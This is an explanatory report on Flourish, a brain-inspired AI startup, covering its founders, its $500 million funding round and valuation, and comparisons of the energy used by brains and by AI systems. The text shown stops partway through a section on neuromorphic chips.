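# Flourish, the brain-inspired AI startup, and its $500 million funding round

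## What Flourish is and what it says it will build

SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (June 4, 2026) relayed a Wired report on Flourish, a startup that builds AI models on ideas taken from the human brain. The company had raised $500 million in a deal that valued it at $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, supplied about a fifth of the money.

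Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist and software engineer, founded Flourish in 2025. Its offices and laboratory are in New York. Their premise is that a human brain perceives, reasons and learns on roughly 20 watts, while the leading AI systems need data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts. Flourish wants to find out how the brain does this and build AI that works the same way. The company first came to public notice on April 30, 2026, when Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Reardon was raising money to develop energy-efficient AI.

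### Terms from computing and from neuroscience

Flourish hopes to improve on the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units joined by numbers called weights, which set how strongly each unit influences the next. During training, a program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even when a user tells the model something new in conversation.

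Nearly all of this arithmetic involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Engineers run it on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of such multiplications at once. A GPU stores the weights in memory and must fetch them to the circuits that do the calculating, and moving data back and forth uses energy.

A neuron is a cell that sends out a brief electrical pulse when it has received enough signals from other neurons. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which most neuroscientists think is a large part of how brains learn. The units and weights of an artificial network loosely imitate neurons and synapses, but the differences affect energy use. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) lists the main ones: neurons signal sparsely, and only when something happens;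 vast numbers of them work at the same time; and the brain computes in the same place where it stores its memories, with no separate memory bank.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them, and connectomics is the making and study of such maps. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) uses a fruit fly connectome with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, or about 360 synapses per neuron. Flourish is interested in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and particularly in cortical columns. These are vertical groups of neurons that some researchers regard as a unit of computation the cortex repeats many times. If they are right, understanding one column well would mean understanding a good deal about all of them. Much of Flourish's plan depends on this view, which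 is far from certain.

### The founders

Reardon came to neuroscience after a career in software. At Microsoft in the 1990s, he started the project that became Internet Explorer, for some years the most widely used web browser. Tech Times credits him with creating the browser, while Lux Capital's *Announcing Thomas Reardon as Lux's Newest Venture Partner* describes him as "helping build" it. He later worked on software for mobile phones, earned a degree in literature and classical languages at Columbia University, and completed a doctorate in neuroscience there in 2016.

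One piece of Reardon's doctoral-era research bears directly on Flourish. In 2016 he and several colleagues described in *Neuron* an improved strain of rabies virus for tracing brain circuits. The virus crosses synapses backwards, from the receiving neuron to the sending one, so an experimenter who infects a chosen neuron can see which others send signals to it. Reardon has therefore done lab work on how neurons connect, although this method traces the inputs to selected cells and does not map a whole piece of tissue.

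In 2015, before finishing his doctorate, Reardon founded CTRL-labs with other neuroscientists from Columbia. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company in 2019 for between $500 million and $1 billion, according to press reports. Reardon stayed on as a vice president in Reality Labs, the division that develops Meta's headsets and glasses. According to Bloomberg, he led the work there on the Neural Band, a wristband that Meta put on sale with a pair of display glasses on September 30, 2025 (Meta, 2025). Sensors in the band detect the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist, a technique called surface electromyography, and software turns the signals into commands such as a click or a scroll. Muscles vary a lot from person to person, so Meta drew on research with nearly 200,000 participants to make a band that works for almost any wearer from the start.

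Reardon has shown that he can turn a result from physiology into a product people can buy, which is impressive. But although Tech Times calls CTRL-labs a brain-computer interface company, its band reads muscles, at the far end of the nervous system from the cortex, and its engineers could build it without knowing how the cortex computes. Flourish needs him to make a product from an account of how the cortex computes, which nobody has yet.

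Williams spent 12 years at Amazon and rose to vice president of device software and services. From late 2022 he also sat on the S-team, a group of 29 senior managers who advise the chief executive, Andy Jassy. Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon loses devices VP and member of elite CEO advisory* (2025) reported in October 2025 that he had left his post and would remain as an adviser until the end of the year. Williams wrote at the time that he had been working on his exit all year, but he did not disclose his plans. Flourish was founded during his last year at Amazon. One of his final projects there was Vega, an operating system meant to replace Google's Android on Amazon's Fire TV devices and to run faster on cheaper hardware. That experience has little to do with neuroscience, but it is quite relevant to what Flourish says it will do first, which is to get a model running on a small device in the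 home.

SiliconANGLE names only Reardon and Williams as founders, but *Joshua T. Vogelstein, Ph.D*, a staff page on the site of Flourish investor Catalio Capital, lists Vogelstein as a co-founder too. Vogelstein is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University and a venture partner at Catalio. He also co-founded the Open Connectome Project and Gigantum, which Nvidia later bought. His published work comes closest to what Flourish proposes. He and six other researchers, including his brother Jacob, wrote *Biological processing units*, a paper on using an insect's connectome as the basis for an artificial neural network.

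Jacob Vogelstein's role at Flourish is less clear. He is Catalio's managing partner and previously conceived and led MICrONS, a brain-mapping program funded by the US intelligence community. George Petrocheilos, Catalio's other founder, told the business news site citybiz that the concept behind Flourish came from MICrONS. The citybiz article, reprinted on the job-search site Simplify's page *Flourish AI*, lists Joshua Vogelstein and Catalio as a firm among the co-founders. Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026), a local news story based partly on the same article, lists both brothers as founders. The citybiz version is more likely to be right, since it relies on an email from Petrocheilos and agrees with Catalio's own page on Joshua.

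### The plan

The founders say they are looking for the brain's "core algorithm", but Jacob Vogelstein used the plural, "the algorithms underlying intelligence", in a remark that citybiz relayed from Wired. The difference matters because some experts doubt that a single core algorithm exists, as Chowdhry reports in *Flourish*, an article for the business site Pulse 2.0 that also relays Wired. If they are right, a search for one algorithm must fail, but a search for several useful principles could still succeed. Chowdhry adds that the company's supporters would consider even a partial breakthrough valuable.

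Flourish plans to conduct the search in its own neuroscience laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes, which can cost millions of dollars each and show much smaller structures than light microscopes. Neuroscientists will study cortical columns and map their circuits, and AI researchers working beside them will try to turn any principles they find into new model designs. Other companies are also looking for alternatives to the standard LLM. SiliconANGLE mentions Cartesia AI, whose models use mathematics first developed for navigation in space, and Meta, which has an architecture for robots called JEPA. Neither of those efforts depends on new experiments with brain tissue. Flourish's engineers can't get far with the founders' approach until the neuroscience produces something they can use.

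Flourish calls the system it wants to build Cortex AI. The company describes it as a synthetic intelligence that would match the human brain in computing capacity, learning efficiency and low power use, drawing no more than 50 watts. According to citybiz's summary of the Wired report, founders Reardon and Williams do not really know how to build such a system, but believe that a well-funded team of neuroscientists and AI researchers can find out. This is normal for a research program, but it means that Cortex AI is currently a goal without a published design.

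The nearer-term product is more modest. SiliconANGLE reported that Flourish plans to offer a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices and is in talks with an unnamed chipmaker about a processor to run it. Researchers use "continual learning" to mean learning from new experience after the initial training without losing earlier knowledge. An assistant with this ability could learn and retain its owner's habits or vocabulary, whereas an ordinary LLM has fixed weights. The company is also developing a memory system modeled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories.

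SiliconANGLE describes the continuously learning model as something Flourish intends to make available, while Chowdhry writes that, according to Reardon, Flourish "has already built models capable of continuous learning". These accounts can both be true, since a company can have a model working in the laboratory and still be years from selling it. But "continuous learning" is a broad term. Any neural network will keep learning if someone keeps training it, and the hard part is preventing new learning from overwriting the old. Without a published test, nobody outside the company can tell how well Flourish's models do this.

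The two reports also give different timetables. SiliconANGLE says Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years, or by the middle of 2031. Chowdhry describes a research effort that could take five to ten years to realize in full, ending between 2031 and 2036. Both were relaying the same Wired article, so the difference probably does not reflect a change of plan. The figures are consistent if the five years refer to a scientific finding and the ten to a finished system. Neither report defines a breakthrough, so it will be hard to hold Flourish to the five-year date, and the consumer model has no date. Reardon's history suggests the longer figure is safer to rely on. Ten years passed between the founding of CTRL-labs and the sale of the first Neural Band, even though physiologists had known for decades that muscles give off measurable electrical signals.

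### What exists so far

By June 2026 Flourish had money, a building and a small staff, but its microscopes and processor were still only planned. Hoodline, citing Wired, reported that the company had moved into premises with a data center in Manhattan's West SoHo and had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March. The best-known person associated with Flourish is Greg Wayne, a longtime researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Chowdhry says that Flourish recruited Wayne, whereas Hoodline lists him among the company's advisers and investors. Tech Times noted on June 6 that Flourish had not yet shown a working system that matched its ambitions.

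Between June and early December 2026, Flourish published no papers or benchmark results, released no product, and announced no new hires in the press. The company expects its science to take five years or more, so this silence is weak evidence of anything. But every technical claim about Flourish's models still rests on what the founders have told reporters.

People looking for news of Flourish could also confuse it with companies that have similar names. Flourish Science, of Palo Alto, makes digital tools for wellbeing, and Flourish Robots (2026), of San Francisco, introduced a home robot in September. Simplify's page combines Flourish Science's profile, founding date and headquarters with a list of strengths and risks for Reardon's company. That list includes a warning that the $2.5 billion valuation would unravel if Cortex AI missed "a 2027 benchmark". The June reports of the company's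 plans mention no such benchmark, and a 2027 deadline would be odd given that Flourish expects its breakthrough to take up to five years.

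## How the $500 million round was put together

Flourish first appeared in the news on April 30, 2026, when Bloomberg reported that it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bloomberg warned that the terms could still change. Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors. Both are venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies knowing that many of them will fail. Google Ventures, now called GV, is the investment arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

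The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, which relayed Bloomberg's report, said the round was about $500 million and that Lux and GV were expected to lead it. Almost ten years earlier, the two firms led the Series A, an early funding round, for Reardon's previous company, CTRL-labs. Lux co-founder Josh Wolfe was an early backer of CTRL-labs, according to Fortune (2019).

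Five weeks later, on June 4, Wired reported that Flourish had raised the money. The amount and valuation had not changed since the spring. Flourish and its main investors had probably agreed on the valuation by the end of April and spent May finding other investors to complete the round.

It is less clear how much of the money had arrived. Tech Times wrote that the round closed around June 4, but that is also the day the news came out. Hoodline more cautiously described "committed funding". Investors sometimes promise a sum and pay it in installments, and may hold back later ones until the company makes progress. Prometheus, an AI startup that Bezos leads, considered something similar in its early days. Reuters saw an offer letter that outlined more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing through Series B. None of the June reports describes installments at Flourish, but if there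 are any, the company could have much less than $500 million in the bank.

Some money must have come in well before June, because Flourish already had its two dozen or so researchers to pay by the end of March, a month before Bloomberg reported the talks.

### What each investor put in

Bezos is the only investor whose contribution is public. He started with $50 million and, according to the business technology site i-SCOOP, nearly doubled it to around $100 million after other high-profile investors joined. This matches SiliconANGLE's report that he supplied about a fifth of the total.

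The other $400 million came from a group that included GV, Lux and Catalio Capital, a healthcare fund. Nobody has published how they divided it. Lux Capital's *Each of our companies has the potential to change the world* gives the firm's usual range as $100,000 to $100 million per investment. If Lux kept to that range, at least $300 million came from GV, Catalio and investors the reports do not name.

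The $500 million bought 20% of Flourish if the $2.5 billion valuation is "post-money," meaning it includes the new cash, or 16.7% if it is "pre-money," meaning it leaves that cash out. Flourish would have been worth $2 billion before the round in the first case and $3 billion after it in the second. Bezos's $100 million would have bought 4% or 3.3% of the company, respectively. It is unclear from the reports which kind of valuation this is, but startups like to quote the larger, post-money number, so 20% is the better guess.

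Both calculations also assume that every investor paid the same price. Bezos may have invested his first $50 million earlier, at a lower valuation. That sum would have bought 5% of the company at a valuation of $1 billion, for example, but only 2% at $2.5 billion. His stake could therefore be a few percentage points larger than the calculations suggest, though he would still be a small shareholder.

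### Which round it was, and who led it

Startups usually name their funding rounds in order, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. Catalio's co-founder George Petrocheilos called the Flourish deal "seed financing" in his email to citybiz, which Simplify reprints. Fundbat, a website that compiles funding data, lists it as a Series A. De la Maza's *Flourish Raises $500M, Jeff Bezos Boosts Stake* calls it a Series G, which is surely a mistake, since that would make it roughly the eighth round for a company founded the year before.

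Catalio took part in the deal, so its account should carry more weight than a database's. A $500 million seed round is unusual, but AI startups have used the term for very large rounds. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that is trying to train AI with less data and computing power, raised a $180 million seed round in January 2026, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

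The accounts also differ on who led the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the other investors usually accept them. Raising.fi's *Flourish Raises $500 Million to Advance AI Research* names Bezos as the lead. AlleyWatch (2026), which tracks New York startups, and i-SCOOP both name Lux and GV. Petrocheilos said that Catalio co-led.

The evidence that Bezos led the round is weak. Lux and GV had agreed to take large parts by April, and Bezos doubled his check after seeing who else had joined, which suggests he was following other investors. Catalio's claim is harder to interpret. Perhaps it led the round jointly with Lux and GV, since Petrocheilos mentioned a "top-tier investor syndicate" alongside his firm. Or perhaps Catalio co-led a smaller seed round, Lux and GV led a bigger one after it, and the $500 million is the sum of both. An earlier seed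 round would explain where the money to pay staff in March came from, and would also mean that some investors bought in at a valuation below $2.5 billion.

### Investors with two roles

Two of the firms that bought shares in Flourish have close ties to the people who sold the shares. Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital. When Lux announced his appointment, it said he would find investments, sit on boards and build new companies through a program called Lux Labs. Starting a company and bringing it to Lux is therefore close to what the firm asked him to do, although there are no reports that Flourish came out of Lux Labs.

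Catalio calls itself a co-founder of Flourish as well as a co-lead investor. Joshua Vogelstein is a venture partner at Catalio and a co-founder of Flourish. His brother Jacob is primarily responsible for making Catalio's investments in private companies and sits on the investment committee of its main fund strategy, according to Catalio Capital's page *R. Jacob Vogelstein, Ph.D*.

These ties make the price less informative to outsiders. In an ordinary round, the founders want a high valuation because they give up less of the company for the same cash, and the investors want a low one. The price they agree on is therefore some evidence of what a skeptical buyer would pay. It is weaker evidence when the same people are on both sides of the deal. Catalio presumably owned part of Flourish before the round, though it has not disclosed how much. Suppose it owned 5%. That stake would be worth $100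 million on paper if the company were valued at $2 billion before the new money, but only $50 million at $1 billion. A high price would make Catalio's new shares more expensive, but it would also raise the paper value of its old ones. Reardon's job at Lux could instead lower the price, since a founder might offer a better deal to the firm he works for.

So the ties do not show whether $2.5 billion was too much or too little. They are also not unusual for Catalio. Catalio Capital's *Continues Successful Strategy of Discovering and Investing in Breakthrough Biomedical Technologies* lists two other new companies, Rhapsogen and TBD Pharma, that its venture partners co-founded and the firm helped to launch. People with ties to a company often know more about it than strangers do. Lux has watched Reardon work since the early days of CTRL-labs, and the Vogelsteins know the science well. It would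 be useful to know whether Reardon and the brothers took part in their firms' decisions to invest, but the reports leave this out.

Lux and Catalio, though, are not independent judges of what Flourish is worth. The investments by GV and Bezos are better evidence, since neither investor is reported to have helped found the company. But that evidence is imperfect, because GV had backed Reardon before and $100 million is not much money to Bezos.

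### Why investors pay for a company with no product

The Next Web concluded that the investors based the price on the founder, the team and the size of the problem, since Flourish had no results. Such an investment can make sense even if the company will probably fail, because investors can lose only the money they put in, but a large success can return it many times over.

If an investor buys shares at a valuation of $2.5 billion, including the new money, and Flourish becomes worth $100 billion, the shares would rise 40-fold. Assuming failure returns nothing, the investor would need a 1-in-40 chance (2.5%) of that success to break even on average. The chance needed is actually higher, because this calculation ignores dilution and the time it takes to get a return.

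Dilution happens when a company issues new shares to raise more money, which shrinks the percentage that earlier investors own. If a company sells 20% of itself in a later round, they keep 80% of their previous share, and after three such rounds they keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original share. Flourish will probably need more rounds, because $500 million spread over ten years is $50 million a year, which has to cover electron microscopes, a data center, perhaps a new processor, and the salaries of AI researchers.

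Time matters because the investor could have put the money elsewhere. At 10% a year, a dollar grows to $2.59 in ten years, so Flourish has to beat that. Putting the two together gives a simple formula:

chance needed = (valuation today × growth elsewhere) ÷ (fraction of the stake kept × value if successful)

The size of the investment cancels out, so the chance of success needed is the same for Bezos as for a much smaller shareholder. For a success worth $100 billion after ten years and three more rounds, it is (2.5 × 2.59) ÷ (0.512 × 100), or about 13%. The table shows other cases, and its five-year column is based on two more rounds.

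| Value of Flourish if it succeeds | Ignoring dilution and time | Success in 5 years | Success in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 10% | 25% | 51% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 6.3% | 13% |
| $250 billion | 1% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years, according to SiliconANGLE. If success takes ten years instead, investors need it to be twice as likely. The return they demand has a larger effect. Venture investors usually want well over 10% a year from something this risky, and at 20% the ten-year figure for a $100 billion success rises from 13% to 30%. If the $2.5 billion valuation excludes the $500 million raised, every figure in the table rises by a fifth. If a failed Flourish could still return half of the investors' money after ten years, the 13% would fall to about 10.5%.

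Flourish would have to do more than cut electricity bills to be worth $100 billion. The Next Web estimated that halving the energy needed to run AI models would save one of the largest cloud companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the saving is $500 million, four such companies buy the technology, and Flourish keeps half of the savings, it would earn $1 billion a year. At 20 times its yearly earnings, it would be worth $20 billion. On the ten-year assumptions, investors would then need a 63% chance of success, which is far too much to expect from a search for the brain's algorithms. To justify the price, Flourish would have to do something bigger, such as replacing a good part of the chips that cloud companies buy or selling a kind of AI that others cannot make. Its potential customers have the money for that, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend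 more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Another sale like that of CTRL-labs would not be enough either. CTRL-labs had raised a little over $67 million by August 2019, and Facebook paid roughly 7 to 15 times that, between $500 million and $1 billion. The same price for Flourish would be 20% to 40% of the valuation its investors have already agreed to. They might still get their money back, because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which pay them before the founders in a sale, but they would not make enough profit to cover their losses on failed investments.

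Investors can also make gains on paper long before anyone knows whether the science works. Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its valuation in January, though it still had no product. Lux co-led the round, and GV took part. Both firms therefore own stakes in two companies trying to make AI cheaper by different routes, and one large success could cover the loss on the other. That gives a venture firm good reason to invest in Flourish at odds that would frighten someone investing their savings, so its investment is weak evidence that it expects Flourish to succeed.

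### How the round compares with others

Flourish's round was large but not extraordinary for 2026. Stanciuc places the company among startups pursuing more efficient AI and describes a growing group of "neolabs", companies that do research first and build products later. AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's startup, raised about $1 billion in March, and Mirendil raised $200 million in June. Emulate, another company of this kind, was still in talks with investors in September, as Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Flapping Airplanes is the closest match to Flourish in age and purpose, and by October it had raised twice as much in a single round, at 2.4 times the valuation.

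These comparisons make $2.5 billion look like a normal price for Flourish's market, but they are a poor guide to whether the company was worth that much. Investors set each of these valuations partly by looking at the others, so if one is too high, the rest probably are too.

Bezos has a much bigger commitment to Prometheus, which he runs with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. He was the largest backer of its $6.2 billion Series A. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reported that the company, which has about 150 employees, then raised another $12 billion, 24 times the size of Flourish's round. Prometheus is building AI tools to help engineers design and manufacture products such as jet engines and medical devices. Bezos also invested in Physical Intelligence, which makes AI for robots, in 2024 (Goldman, 2025). Flourish is one of several AI investments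 for him, and a fairly small one. Prometheus is a better guide to where he expects AI to pay off, because he works there as well as investing in it.

The Biological Computing Co., which also wants to use neurons to make computing more efficient, raised $25 million in February 2026. That is one-twentieth of what Flourish raised four months later with no published results. *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes how the company's founders grow living neurons on a grid of electrodes, turn data such as images into patterns of electrical stimulation, and record how the cells respond. They then try to turn those responses into software. In an early test in 2021, they fed stock market prices to a dish of neurons and found that the cells recognized patterns in the data. The company has a few simple uses for its technology, including improving images and speeding up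 classification. Some of the difference in funding is because a laboratory full of electron microscopes costs more to run than a few dishes of cells. Much of the rest is probably due to Reardon, whose last company had made money for people who were deciding whether to back Flourish.

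## Whether AI could run on the power of a brain

Flourish wants Cortex AI to run on 50 watts or less. The target is based on a comparison that Hoodline repeats from citybiz, in which a human brain uses about 20 watts and a single AI training chip uses more than 30 times as much. SiliconANGLE adds that the company hopes to cut the chip's figure by more than tenfold. That is consistent with the target, since 30 times 20 watts is 600 watts, and going from 600 to 50 is a twelvefold cut. Tech Times gives the target as 20 to 50 watts, and reaching 20 would be a thirtyfold cut.

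The cut would be much bigger for the largest LLMs, which don't fit on one chip and have to be spread over several. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modeled DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese LLM, on a group of ten chips that draws up to 12.5 kilowatts. Reducing that to 50 watts would be a 250-fold cut. But a laptop drawing about 50 watts can already run a small LLM, so the power target only means something together with the other half of the promise, that Cortex AI will match a human brain in computing capacity.

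### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, so energy is power multiplied by time. One watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. A brain running at 20 watts uses 20 watt-hours in an hour and 480 in a day.

Comparisons of brains and machines often confuse power with energy. Fortune (2020) reported that AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a champion Go player in 2016, drew one megawatt during play, "enough to power about 100 homes for a day". But a megawatt is a rate of energy use, so the comparison also needs a duration. An average American home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). A hundred homes therefore use 2.9 megawatt-hours a day, which AlphaGo would use in about three hours, a plausible length for a game of Go. Fortune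 also reported that the brain used 50,000 times less energy, which is sound if the megawatt figure is right, because AlphaGo and its opponent played for the same time.

Unlike a brain, a chip in a data center works for many people at once. If a 600-watt chip serves 30 users, it uses 20 watts per user, the same as a brain.

Real servers come fairly close to this. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on a server with two graphics cards. Under heavy load, the server handled about 20 conversations at a time and drew 1,375 watts, or 69 watts per conversation. It produced 1,494 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, using 0.92 joules per token. The brain of a person speaking 150 words a minute uses about 8 joules per word. By this crude measure, the server already uses less energy per word, though a word from a mid-sized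 LLM and a word from a person may not be worth the same.

The 600-watt figure may also overstate actual power use. Each card in this server could draw up to 600 watts, but the two averaged about 400 each. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a warning from the ML.ENERGY benchmark that estimates based on a chip's rated power can be up to 4.1 times too high.

### How long a brain could run on one query

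It is fairer to measure the energy an AI system uses for a particular job and work out how long a brain could run on the same amount. Google has measured this for ordinary chatbot use in its own data centers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the energy used to serve the Gemini app, including energy for idle machines and cooling, by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which would run a brain for 43 seconds.

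A person who takes more than 43 seconds to write a reply of the same quality uses more brain energy than Gemini used electricity. The brain's 20 watts also excludes the energy used by the rest of the body, which feeds and cools the brain. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts in total, and would therefore use Gemini's 864 joules in less than nine seconds.

Harder jobs take far more energy. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated the energy used by long queries in which a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Luo and colleagues measured the energy their server used on competition math problems and coding tasks, run one at a time. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in Skeptical Science, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by his own work with Claude Code, an AI agent that plans, writes and runs code. He typed 1,138 prompts in eight weeks,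 and each led to about 12 calls to the model, which mostly reread its earlier work.

| Job | Energy | Time a brain could run on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | Elsworth and colleagues, measured |
| Long reasoning query | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes | Oviedo and colleagues, estimated |
| Competition math problem, run alone | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | Luo and colleagues, measured |
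| One prompt to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | Skeptical Science, estimated |
| Coding task, run alone | 830 Wh | 41.5 hours | Luo and colleagues, measured |

If a programmer had finished that last coding task in an hour, their brain would have used about 1/40 of the server's energy. So the brain has an advantage for some work, but it depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. Luo and colleagues gave a whole server to one agent, and the processors kept drawing power while the agent waited for its tests to finish.

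In competition math, the most efficient AI model uses less energy per correct answer than a human brain, while the least efficient uses far more. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models on busy, shared hardware. Among those that scored above 80% on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Including the rest of the data center, at Google's ratio of about 1.7, raises the range to between 2.6 and 85 watt-hours. A human contestant's brain uses 60 watt-hours over the three-hour, 15-problem contest, which is 4 per correct answer with a perfect score and 12 with five right.

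Hausfather's agents used about 170 kilowatt-hours over the eight weeks, an average of 126 watts, or about the power of six brains. He is a heavy user, and his estimate could be off by a factor of two either way. Even so, 126 watts is much closer to Flourish's 50 watts than a comparison with data centers would suggest.

Nobody outside the companies can make these calculations precisely for the leading models. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy its models use compared with one another. The article cites an outside estimate that the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly four times as much energy as the smaller ones.

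### The energy of learning

The brain uses much less energy than AI to learn. Running at 20 watts, it uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Ostrovsky writes that the final training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

A rough figure in watt-hours follows from the amount of calculation. Ostrovsky puts a recent training run for a leading LLM at around 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used for training, can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a long run. Its share of the power of an eight-chip server is at most 1,275 watts. That gives:

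10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) × 1,275 watts ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 89 gigawatt-hours

That much energy could power about 28,000 human brains from birth to age 18. Newer chips would lower the figure, and cooling would raise it. Developers also run many experiments and abandon many models before the final training run. At OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run used less than a quarter of the computing for research and development. The total energy would therefore probably power more than 110,000 brains to age 18.

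Defenders of LLMs can fairly object that a child's brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and that anyone who counts developers' failed experiments against a model should count evolution's against the child. Nobody knows how to estimate that sensibly. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the strengths of some 100 trillion synapses. It must mostly encode a plan for building a brain and the rules by which the brain learns. This is good news for Flourish, because rules that fit in a genome are at least short enough to write down.

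The other complaint is that one training run serves everybody. ChatGPT had roughly a billion users in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures. Four times 89 gigawatt-hours, divided among a billion people, is about 360 watt-hours each, or the energy a brain uses in 18 hours. Nobody can copy a trained brain, so each person has to learn separately. Companies often replace their models and have to train the new ones, but the energy used per user stays small.

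*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the vast majority of AI's energy use to running trained models. Flourish would therefore save more electricity by making models more efficient to run than by making them more efficient to train.

### Where the energy goes

Of the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured, the AI chips used 58%. The ordinary processors and memory in the same machines used 25%, idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods used 10%, and cooling and other overhead used 8%. Ostrovsky says that cooling uses a larger share and that the chips use less than half of an AI data center's power. Google's data centers are unusually efficient, so both accounts may be right.

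This split limits how much energy a better algorithm could save in an existing data center. If Flourish cut the energy use of Google's AI chips twelvefold and changed nothing else, the prompt would still take about 0.11 watt-hours, nearly half the current amount. Some of the overhead would fall with the chips' energy use, but the ordinary processors would still use as much as before.

An AI chip uses energy for arithmetic and for moving data to and from memory. The server that Luo and colleagues tested had to read all 27 billion weights to produce one token, which at two bytes each is 54 gigabytes. With a single user, it produced about 48 tokens, or about 36 words, a second, so it was moving about 2.6 terabytes of data every second. Lowering each card's power limit from 600 to 400 watts did not slow the server down, because memory speed was what limited it.

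Data centers reduce this waste by batching, which means fetching a set of weights once and using it for many conversations. The server used 29.8 joules per token when it worked on one math problem at a time and 0.92 joules when it handled about 20 chats together, a 32-fold difference.

A device in one person's home can't do much batching. At 29.8 joules per token, this model would produce fewer than two tokens a second on 50 watts. Smaller models and low-power chips would do better, but the memory problem is still worst on consumer devices. Flourish's first planned product is a model for these devices, where the brain's design should also help most.

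Engineers estimate the power that a chip uses for switching with a short formula:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch at each tick of the chip's clock, and frequency is the number of ticks per second. Capacitance measures how much charge a signal has to move, and it grows with the length of the wire. The formula does not apply directly to neurons, which work by pumping salts across a membrane, but each term has a rough counterpart in the brain.

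The brain's sparse signaling keeps activity low. The Next Web also notes that most neurons have no connection to most others. Keeping memory and computation in the same place shortens the wiring, which lowers its capacitance. A nerve pulse is about a tenth of a volt, while a chip typically runs at several times that, and power depends on the square of the voltage. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock runs through billions of cycles.

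Slow, low-voltage parts make mistakes. Many synapses fail to pass on a large share of the signals that reach them, and the brain compensates by spreading its work over a huge number of cells. A digital chip has to get nearly every bit right, so its designers add a safety margin to the voltage, which uses more energy.

Still, a single operation in the brain may not use dramatically less energy than one in a chip. If 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal a second, 20 watts is 0.2 trillionths of a joule per signal. An H100 at full speed, including its share of the server's power, uses about 1.3 trillionths per calculation, roughly six times as much. The synapse figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and one signal may do more useful work than one multiplication. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, much of the brain's advantage comes from needing fewer operations and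 moving less data. That would support Flourish's decision, as The Next Web describes it, to look for new algorithms instead of designing new chips.

### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

Other researchers have built neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of neurons, such as signaling only when something happens. In 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that picked out people and vehicles in live video while drawing 63 milliwatts.

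In 2018 a team at the Canadian company Applied Brain Research used Loihi, Intel's best-known neuromorphic chip, to run a small network that detected a spoken phrase. Loihi used about 109 times less energy per decision than a GPU, but only about five times less than Movidius, a conventional low-power chip. GPUs are inefficient at such a small task, so almost any specialized chip would compare well with one.

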